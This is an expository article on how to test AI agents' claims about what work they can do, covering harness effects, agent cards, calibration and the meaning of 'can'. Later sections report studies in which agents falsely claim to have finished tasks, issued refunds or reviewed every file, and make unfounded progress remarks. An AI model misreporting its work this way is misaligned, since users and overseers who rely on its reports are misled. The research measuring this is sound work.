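# Testing an AI agent's claims about what kinds of work it can do

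## What it means for an agent to say it can do a kind of work

When an AI agent says it can do a kind of work, it makes a general ability claim, which is a statement about a whole category of tasks made before the agent has seen them. People and other software assign work based on these claims. An agent may overstate what it can do or disclaim work it would have done well.

Suppose a small firm signs up for a bookkeeping agent, and the agent's first message to the owner is "I can reconcile your bank statements." Reconciling a statement means matching each line with an entry in the firm's ledger and accounting for any differences, such as a bank fee that nobody recorded or a payment that someone entered twice. The owner has not uploaded anything yet, so the agent's claim is about the firm's statements in general, including ones the bank has not issued. It is not a forecast about a particular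 statement, such as March's, or a report that the agent has finished reconciling it.

### What the "I" refers to

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* breaks an agent down into a language model that does the reasoning, tools, which are outside functions the model can call, and instructions that set out how the agent should behave. Developers call the software around these parts the scaffold or the harness. It passes messages back and forth, runs the tools, and determines how much of its earlier work the model gets to see. The invented bookkeeper might use the same model as many other products. It is a bookkeeper because it has an instruction to flag unmatched lines and never delete them, a tool that opens the bank's PDF files, and another that reads the ledger.

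"Agent" here means the model together with its harness, because the same model can have quite different abilities in different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives a clear recent example. It reports the model's results under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model selected. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At the low reasoning effort setting, the gap was much wider, at 17.5% and 98.0%. Whether GPT-6 Astra can solve such games therefore depends on the harness it runs in.

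OpenAI had reported the same effect two months earlier with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize's own runs also show the effect, which matters because OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its model's scores.

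Puzzle games that reward memory may be a special case, so more ordinary work is a useful check. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects comparisons in which the model stays fixed and only the surrounding software, or harness, changes. On a small benchmark of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, and the public data are not enough to identify which component causes the difference.

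The finance evidence, which is closest to bookkeeping, points the other way. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three open-source harnesses. The choice of harness had only a modest effect on output quality but a substantial one on running time, and no harness was consistently best for both models. All three were established frameworks, so the comparison may not have included a poor one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every change of software greatly changes what an agent can do.

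An unchanged overall score can also hide a change in ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without making the system stronger overall. It also measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web browsing benchmark, where the estimate is very uncertain, to 0.852 on one that involves reproducing scientific results. Suppose the invented bookkeeper's developer replaces the tool that reads PDF files. The agent can now handle scanned statements that it used to fail on, but it makes mistakes on accounts with foreign currency. Its average score may not change, and it will still tell every new customer that it can reconcile bank statements, even though that claim is now less accurate for a firm that trades in euros.

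### Where agents make the claim

The most familiar setting is conversation, where a user asks what the agent can do and the model composes an answer on the spot. The answer may be different the next day. A second setting is delegation, where one agent passes part of a job to another. For example, an agent closing a firm's books for the quarter might look for a specialist to reconcile the accounts, and it needs a way to find out which specialists exist and what they can do.

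The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, standardises that exchange. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that Google released the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, that version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and that more than 150 organisations now support it. Each agent has an "agent card", a structured file that its operator usually publishes at a fixed place on the agent's web domain. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares it to a business card. A client agent reads the card to judge whether the remote agent suits a task. Operators can also place cards in a registry, which other agents can search by skill.

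Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the fields. The table gives the main ones, with entries for the invented bookkeeper.

| Field | Required | What it holds | Invented bookkeeper's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | A readable name | Bookkeeping Agent |
| description | yes | The agent's purpose | Keeps the books of small firms |
| version | yes | The version of the agent | 1.0.0 |
| supported_interfaces | yes | Addresses and connection methods, in order of preference | One address |
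| capabilities | yes | Optional protocol features, such as streaming | Streaming: yes |
| default_input_modes, default_output_modes | yes | Types of file or text the agent takes and returns | PDF in, spreadsheet out |
| skills | yes | The agent's abilities, one entry for each | One entry, as follows |
| skill: id and name | yes | An identifier and a readable name | reconcile-bank; Bank reconciliation |
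| skill: description | yes | A detailed account of the skill | Reconciles bank statements with the ledger |
| skill: tags | yes | Keywords | bookkeeping, bank, ledger |
| skill: examples | no | Sample requests | "Reconcile our March statement" |

Despite its name, the "capabilities" field covers technical features of the connection, such as whether the agent can send partial results as it works. The claim about general ability is in the "skills" field, which Google Cloud describes as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at" or, in another version of its definition, "highly likely". Neither wording comes with a number, and the standard skill entry has no field for a success rate, the conditions under which the skill works, or test results. A card can carry a digital signature, which helps a reader check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether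 the agent can do the work the card lists.

Real cards make claims this broad. Atlassian's *Agent skills* says the card for the company's AI product, Rovo, lists "broader task categories" rather than the individual operations the software can perform. Ghumare advises developers that a routing agent reads the skills list to decide whether to send work at all, and that the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation. In the sample code Ghumare reproduces, a programmer typed in the skills. A card may therefore express a developer's opinion of the agent, whereas an answer in conversation is the model's own output. Both are claims about the same assembly, and its later performance can confirm either one.

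### Why the claim matters before there is any result

An agent that delegates work through A2A has much less information than a buyer who can ask a human bookkeeper for references, because the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. According to Ghumare, the client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It receives a card, then a task number, then a series of status updates. It has to choose an agent from the card alone, and an untested card can mislead it. The owner of the invented firm is in much the same position. The owner relies on the agent's claim to decide whether to hand over the March statement or pay an accountant, and will discover any error only later, possibly at tax time.

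Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, argue that an agent needs to know when not to act if failure would be damaging. Long tasks use up time and money even when they fail harmlessly, so an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed is more useful before it starts than after the money is spent.

### Four terms for how a claim can go wrong

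Suppose the invented bookkeeper receives ten statements. Before starting each one, it estimates, as a percentage, its chance of reconciling that statement correctly. An accountant then checks the work and finds eight correct and two wrong.

Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average stated chance of success exceeds its actual success rate. An agent that says 100% every time but succeeds 80% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the average stated chance is lower than the success rate, the agent is underconfident, and the firm pays a person for work that the agent could have done.

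An agent is calibrated if the chances of success it states match how often it succeeds. It succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, and at about 30% of those to which it gives a 30% chance. An agent can be right on average without being calibrated, because errors at the top and bottom of the scale can cancel out.

Discrimination is how well the stated chances separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the average score over all pairs of one success and one failure. A pair scores 1 if the success had the higher stated chance, 0 if it had the lower, and 0.5 if the two were equal. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

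If the bookkeeper gives 80% to each of the ten statements and succeeds at eight, it is calibrated. But the eight successes and two failures make sixteen pairs, all of them ties. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 8 divided by 16, or 0.5. Its confidence matches the number of failures but doesn't help predict which two they will be. The table compares this case with some others, all invented and all with the same eight successes.

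| Stated chances | Average stated | Actual success rate | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% for all ten | 100% | 80% | +20 points | 0.5 |
| 90% for the eight successes, 40% for the two failures | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20% for the eight successes, 10% for the two failures | 18% | 80% | −62 points | 1.0 |

The agent in the third row is more useful to the firm than the one in the first, because the owner has to check only two statements instead of all ten. Yet it is less well calibrated, because everything it rated at 90% succeeded and everything it rated at 40% failed. The last agent is badly underconfident but still sorts the tasks perfectly. A general ability claim resembles the first row if it amounts to one success rate for the whole category. It can be exactly right about the category and still not help the owner pick out the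 statements that need checking.

An experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how the two properties affect decisions. They offered language models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT 4.1 stayed overconfident despite its failures, hardly changed how often it accepted, and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already tell to some degree which contracts it was likely to complete, but had been accepting too many of the others. Across all the models, the choices were about as sensible as the models' stated chances of success allowed, and the main problem was that those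 stated chances were too high.

### From answers to whole tasks

Research on these questions began with single answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. In one, the researchers showed the model an answer it had proposed and asked for the probability that the answer was true. In the other, they trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". A model trained this way on trivia could also separate, to a useful degree, the arithmetic and coding questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on these unfamiliar kinds of question were poorly calibrated. This is a problem for general claims of ability, because a customer's work may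 well be of a kind on which nobody has tested the agent.

Later work moved from answers to whole tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before any attempt, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. On 500 software repair tasks that take many steps, the researchers also asked for a new estimate after each use of a tool. Stronger models have since overtaken the newest ones in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the overconfidence may well have changed. In each of these experiments, the model had a particular question or task to assess, whereas the invented bookkeeper has only the words "bank statements" to go on.

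## How a general claim differs from a forecast or a report on one task

In its first weeks with the firm, the invented bookkeeper tells the owner three things. Before any upload, it makes a general ability claim, "I can reconcile your bank statements." When the March statement arrives, it gives a task forecast, putting its chance of reconciling that statement correctly at 30% because the month includes several payments in euros. An hour later it gives a completion report, "March is reconciled." Different facts make each of these true, and any one can be right while the others are wrong, even though they can sound like the same claim made with more or less confidence.

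### What makes each claim true

Whether a completion report is true depends on a single result. An accountant checking the agent's report on March looks only at the reconciliation it produced. A forecast is right if it matches how often the agent would succeed over many fresh attempts at the same task. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that starts the March reconciliation again may take different steps and get a different result. A general claim also covers variation between tasks, since some bank statements are harder to reconcile than others.

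*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a result from a chance of success when a model answers one question. C is the correctness of one answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. μ (mu) is the model's expected accuracy, the share of right answers it would give if asked the same question endlessly. The same symbols work for agents if x stands for a task and y for one attempt at it. Averaging μ over all the tasks in a category K gives the quantity that a general ability claim describes. In the table, E means a long-run average.

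| Claim | What makes it true or false | For the invented bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Completion report | C(x, y), which is 1 if attempt y at task x meets the success criterion and 0 if not | Whether this reconciliation of March is correct |
| Task forecast | μ(x) = E[C(x, y)], averaged over repeated attempts y at task x | How often the agent would get March right |
| General ability claim | S(K) = E[μ(x)], averaged over tasks x from category K | How often the agent would get the firm's statements right |

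C and μ lead to two kinds of calibration. Response calibration tests how well confidence scores for answers the model has already given match C. In capability calibration, the score is for the question and should equal μ. The word "capability" is a little misleading because μ covers only one question, so a model may have a μ of 0.9 on one trivia question and be bad at trivia overall.

Yang and colleagues found that one answer is a poor guide to μ. They estimated μ for each question by sampling 100 answers, then compared the estimate with whether a single answer was correct. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of trivia questions, the estimates ranged from 0 to 1 both for questions it got right in a single attempt and for those it got wrong.

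They also worked out how much the choice between C and μ affects a model's score for its stated chances. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chances and the target, so lower is better. The two versions are related as follows:

Brier score against μ = expected Brier score against single results − average of μ(1 − μ)

Suppose the invented bookkeeper's true chance on March is 30%, and it says 30%. Its expected score against single results is 0.21, because each result is either 0 or 1. The last term is 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.21, so its score against μ is 0, the best possible. An experiment that runs each task only once can therefore make a good forecaster look worse than it is. AUROC has a similar problem, because if every task were a coin toss, even perfect forecasts could not separate the successes from the failures. Luck affects the overconfidence measure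 less, because it averages out over many tasks.

An agent can also forecast partway through a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at step t as P(Y = 1 | h), the probability of eventual success given the history h up to that step. It uses eventual success because a long task has many valid routes, which makes it hard to define whether a single step is "correct". As the work goes on, the history determines more of the outcome. Once the work is finished, the outcome is fixed, so the only accurate estimates are 0% and 100%. An estimate made after the work is therefore a completion report expressed as a percentage, although researchers often put it in the same table as the forecasts.

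### How the three come apart

Suppose that four in five of the firm's statements are entirely in its own currency, and that the bookkeeper reconciles 95% of these correctly. The rest include payments in euros, and it reconciles 30% of those correctly. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82%, so if it claimed to reconcile about 82% of such statements correctly, that general claim is true. The 30% forecast for March is also right, because the March statement includes euro payments. If the bookkeeper happened to reconcile March correctly, its report that "March is reconciled" is true as well.

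April has no payments in euros, and the agent gives itself a 95% chance of reconciling it correctly. It makes an error of a kind it makes one time in twenty, then reports that April is reconciled. That report is false, but the forecast was still right because it allowed for such errors. The general claim that the agent succeeds 82% of the time was also right, since it allows for failure 18% of the time. One false completion report refutes a general claim only if the claim was that the agent never fails.

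Real agents can have fairly high success rates and still make false reports about individual tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,797 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline customers' requests. The agents completed 78% of the tasks. In 45% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed an action, such as changing a booking or paying a refund, that the records showed it had not taken. About one conversation in ten ended with such a false report. The general claim "These agents can usually handle airline requests" was still true of this set of tasks.

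A true report on one task does little to establish a general claim. An agent that can reconcile 82% of the firm's statements is only about twice as likely to get the first one right as an agent that can reconcile 40%, so one correct reconciliation is weak evidence that the firm has the better agent.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark of AI research, took five machine learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and had an agent running GPT-5 try to beat the older methods that remained. The agent made 15 runs, three on each paper, and beat the older methods in only one, on explaining a model's predictions from time-series data. In that run it also beat the paper's own method. A report of that success would have been true, but anyone who saw only that run would have badly overestimated what the agent could do.

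An agent's honesty about its results is also separate from its ability to do the work. An agent that fails to reconcile any statement and admits it each time reports honestly, but its success rate is zero. If the invented bookkeeper gets 82 of 100 statements right but says "reconciled" after every one, an owner who counts those messages will conclude that it succeeds 100% of the time. Testing a general claim therefore requires checking the work itself.

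Only the general claim covers statements the agent has not seen, because a forecast needs a named task and a completion report needs an attempt. To predict June from March and April, the owner has to assume that June will have the same mix of statements. If the firm starts selling abroad and half its statements include payments in euros, the invented agent's success rate drops to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62.5%, although the agent has not changed. Its earlier forecasts and reports are no less accurate than before, but the 82% figure no longer applies because the firm's mix of statements is different.

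### Forecasts on coding tasks

Most of the experimental evidence is about forecasts and reports, which researchers can check one task at a time. This evidence also bears on general claims, because a set of forecasts implies one. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance on each of 50 tasks and a 70% chance on each of another 50. Together, these forecasts imply that it will get about 80 of the 100 right, even if it never says so. If every forecast equals the true chance for its task, the average forecast must equal the true success rate for the set. If the average is far above the actual rate, the implied general claim is wrong.

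A claim implied by an agent's forecasts on individual tasks differs slightly from one it states outright, because the agent sees each task before forecasting. If asked directly for its success rate over the whole batch, the agent might also give a different number.

Barkan and colleagues report the average forecast in all three of their experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model had to reply with only a percentage. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task privately before giving its forecast. The results may therefore not hold when reasoning is on, which is how many people use these models.

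The warning did not prevent overconfidence in any model. The researchers also ranked the models in each family by general capability to see whether stronger models made better forecasts. The table gives the trends for this experiment and the third, which used longer tasks.

| Family | Overconfidence, short tasks | AUROC, short tasks | Overconfidence during long tasks | AUROC during long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
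| Claude | Falls steadily as models get stronger | Appears to rise as models get stronger | Grows in all Sonnet models | In Sonnet models, rises early, then falls below its starting value |
| GPT and other OpenAI models | No trend | No trend | Falls substantially only in GPT 4o | Rises in all but GPT 5.1 with reasoning on |
| Llama | No trend | No trend | Not tested | Not tested |

The trend among Claude models is encouraging, but most still had a lower AUROC on the short tasks than several Llama and GPT models. Within the Llama and GPT families, a buyer could not have assumed that a stronger model would assess its own limits more accurately.

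The contract experiment is a particularly clean test of an implicit general claim, because the researchers fixed the true success rate in advance. They collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. If each of the nine contracts is either solvable or not, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible sequences. They built all 512 and filled the places with random tasks of the right kind. Exactly half the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and accurate forecasts would have averaged 50%. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, got a slightly modified set.)

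The models could see their earlier contracts and the results of those they had accepted, and were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 raised their profits as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models again did not reliably do better, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. The design is limited because it leaves out tasks that some models solve and others fail, so the contracts were more clear-cut than ordinary work.

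The third experiment used 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, had up to 70 tool calls per task. They made a forecast after each call and a final estimate after submitting their work. The prompt told them that the accuracy of their estimates mattered more than the repairs.

Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but most models' forecasts did not. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, then fell as they slowly became confident on tasks they went on to fail. Models with reasoning turned on forecast about as well as the others or worse. An agent partway through a task may therefore be no better at predicting the outcome than it was at the start.

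No repeat of these experiments on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 was known as of early December 2026. The closest study is Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary's *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers command-line tasks. They asked for a forecast from the task description alone, as Barkan and colleagues had done, but then ran each task 32 times, which gives a direct estimate of μ. They tested GLM-5.2, a strong open model, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts (81%), close to its forecast, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

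All three models were overconfident on average. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, Tmax-9B 55% and Qwen3.5-9B 42%. They overestimated their success rates by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points, so their average forecasts must have been about 86%, 77% and 80%. Treated as general claims about ability, these averages differed much less than the actual success rates, and a customer who used them to choose between the two small models would have picked Qwen3.5-9B, the worse one. On a harder set of 89 tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. The strongest model was the least overconfident, which is some reason to expect the best models of late 2026 to do better still. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger comparison by Barkan and colleagues found one only for Claude.

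### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave the job of estimating to a separate agent that ran on the same model as the worker. They define its target as P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent running on model M succeeds at task t | I)

The experiment varied I, the information available to the estimating agent. Before the work, the agent could see the task and the project's code. During the work, it could also see what the worker had done so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the worker's steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch (the worker's changes to the code). The estimating agent could read files but not change them or run tests.

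The tasks were a random sample of 100 from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| A quarter of the way through | 32 | 65 | 31 |
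| Halfway through | 28 | 58 | 10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 12 | 45 | −10 |
| After the work, ordinary review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 26 | 40 | 20 |

In the ordinary review after the work, the agents put the chance of success at 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex (the actual rate was 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). These figures, which people are most likely to quote from the study, measure how far a reviewer running on the same model overrates finished work. They are not forecasts, because the patches already existed. The estimates made before the work are closer to a general claim, and they were no better. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest success rate of the three, gave an average forecast of 99%.

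In the study, only the estimates made during the work showed underconfidence. As the work went on, GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its stated chance of success on 71% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 97%. At the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. Estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting the outcome. A firm that stopped work whenever the estimate got low would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

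The models' estimates separated successes from failures only weakly, and the study was too small to measure this well. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78). After an ordinary review, it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70), 0.51 and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks, with as few as 22 successes. All three scores were slightly higher before there was a patch to look at, but none of the differences is statistically significant, so the study does not establish that earlier estimates are better.

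Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. On one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, noting that the worker would need an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

They tried to counter this with a bug-finding prompt, which told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a percentage. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a small, sensible-looking patch that also failed. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, found that another function would still drop the new field, and gave 25%.

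The prompt cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2 Codex, estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad patches, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates with a statistical formula gave much better calibration, but such a formula needs past results, which the owner of the invented firm doesn't have. With the other two models, estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones. That would be a real improvement in telling them apart, but it too could be chance.

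Estimates from the end of a task can be much more informative in other kinds of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions, most of which called for long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The agents often dropped one line of search and started another, so their early confidence was about a route they later abandoned. An agent that has found a page confirming its answer may have better evidence than a code reviewer who cannot run the tests. Bank reconciliation might be more like the search tasks, since the agent can check whether the totals agree, but nobody has tested this.

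### Unfounded progress statements and false completion reports

Agents also comment on their work unprompted. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi and colleagues quote several such remarks from one long run, in which the agent was trying to improve a method of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. It wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when its returns, the score on this task, were close to zero. Later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was trying to beat. The agent made each remark after changing the code or launching a job, without testing whether the change helped. The researchers saw subtler versions in many other runs but did not count them.

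*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of overclaiming in completion reports. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and to describe how they had scoped the review. All the files in a scenario would have fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers then checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

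Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review (52.8% of incomplete runs) or did not mention the unopened files. The table shows results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
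|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Making agents share the work with subagents, which are other agents they can start, did not help either. The agents opened more files, but most reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports.

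Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents had done the work they reported, and a report can pass that test even if the work is bad. But agents that falsely claimed a full review also did worse work, missing 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the scenarios demanding, with evidence spread over many files, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates should therefore not be applied to easier work, such as reviewing one month's statement for a small firm.

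False reports are also common outside experiments. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. The agent had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

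How often agents falsely report success depends heavily on the setting. In the customer service tests that Advani examined, agents falsely reported success in 45% of their failures with airline customers and 47% with retail customers, but in only 3% with telecom customers. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This may have reduced false reports, but one such setting is not enough to be sure.

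An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the logs of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. If the hypothetical bookkeeper says it could not reconcile May, the owner can probably believe it, but the owner still doesn't know how many of the other months it got right.

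## Wording the claim so that a test could show it false

Suppose the bookkeeping agent gets three of the firm's first ten bank statements wrong. The owner complains, and the developer replies that the agent can reconcile bank statements but these three were unusual. The owner has no good answer because the claim "I can reconcile your bank statements" contains no number, no description of the statements and no conditions. The developer can therefore make it fit almost any set of results.

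### Why "can" is hard to refute

Linguists call sentences like "dogs have four legs" generics. They make a general statement about a kind of thing without giving a number, so a three-legged dog does not make this one false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that the truth of generics depends only loosely on frequency. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, but reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% are.

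The entry also describes experiments in which people were told that 50%, 30% or even 10% of an unfamiliar kind of animal had some feature. They were often willing to accept the generic sentence that the animals have that feature. People who heard only the generic sentence often guessed that nearly all the animals had it. The experiments didn't test claims about software, but if ability claims work similarly, a developer who has seen an agent succeed half the time could say in good faith that it "can" do the work, and a customer would take that to mean it almost always succeeds.

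Philosophers disagree about whether ability claims are generics. *Ability, modality, and genericity* describes a prominent account on which they are, meaning that an agent "can" do what it generally manages to do, but argues that this is only part of their meaning. Wolfgang Schwarz counters the simple version by pointing out that a pianist can play the piano even if there isn't normally a working piano nearby. An ability claim can therefore leave out the conditions the agent needs as well as its success rate.

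The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses a similar example to separate general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she has a racket, a ball and somewhere to play. Likewise, the invented bookkeeper cannot reconcile March today if its connection to the ledger is down, but it keeps the general ability to do so. A developer can use this distinction to explain away almost any failure by saying that the agent lacked only the specific ability.

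General abilities also vary in breadth. A player who can serve only on a good court with no wind still has a general ability, but philosophers call it "local" because it covers few circumstances. If the invented bookkeeper could handle only clean PDFs from one bank, "I can reconcile bank statements" would still be true in this narrow sense.

Evidence against an agent's claim "I can" is not automatically evidence for "I can't". Kendrick (2025) argues in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity* that "can" is a strong claim in positive sentences and a weak one in negative sentences. Roughly, "it can" implies success across the board, with some exceptions allowed, and "it can't" implies that it has no way to succeed. Neither fits an agent that gets half the statements right, so a yes-or-no answer describes such an agent poorly.

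### Competence, performance and the objection to testing

A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once, so a single result can misrepresent ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance for cases like these. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

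This leads to an objection to testing ability claims at all. If competence is about ideal conditions, a failed test can't prove that the competence is missing, because real conditions are never ideal. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure is evidence of missing competence only if no other explanation is equally good. Its example is a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake may have more to do with how the model receives the word than with how well it reasons.

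Millière and Rathkopf describe several other ways in which a competent model can fail:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. Some models do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers directly compare the probabilities the model gives to each sentence.
- The model may not have enough computation. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out more reasoning.
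- One process inside the model may interfere with another. Researchers found a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but memorised answers still got in its way.

These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about a model's inner capacities from a bad score, but they matter much less to someone who wants to use the agent. The firm's owner needs correct reconciliations from this software, with these files, in the time available. If memorised answers interfere with a sound method, the owner still gets wrong totals.

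Stating the conditions in the claim answers the objection that the agent might have succeeded under different ones. "The agent will succeed in 30 minutes" is false if the agent needs two hours. The developer can then make a new, testable claim about two-hour attempts. A failed test shows that the claim is false as worded, not that the underlying model could never do the work.

### Three readings of "can"

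Even with fixed conditions, "can" could mean at least three things about an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. Researchers have a measure for each:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

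pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts (0.9⁸).

| Success rate for one attempt | At least one success in 5 | 5 out of 5 | 8 out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% | less than 0.01% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% | 2% |
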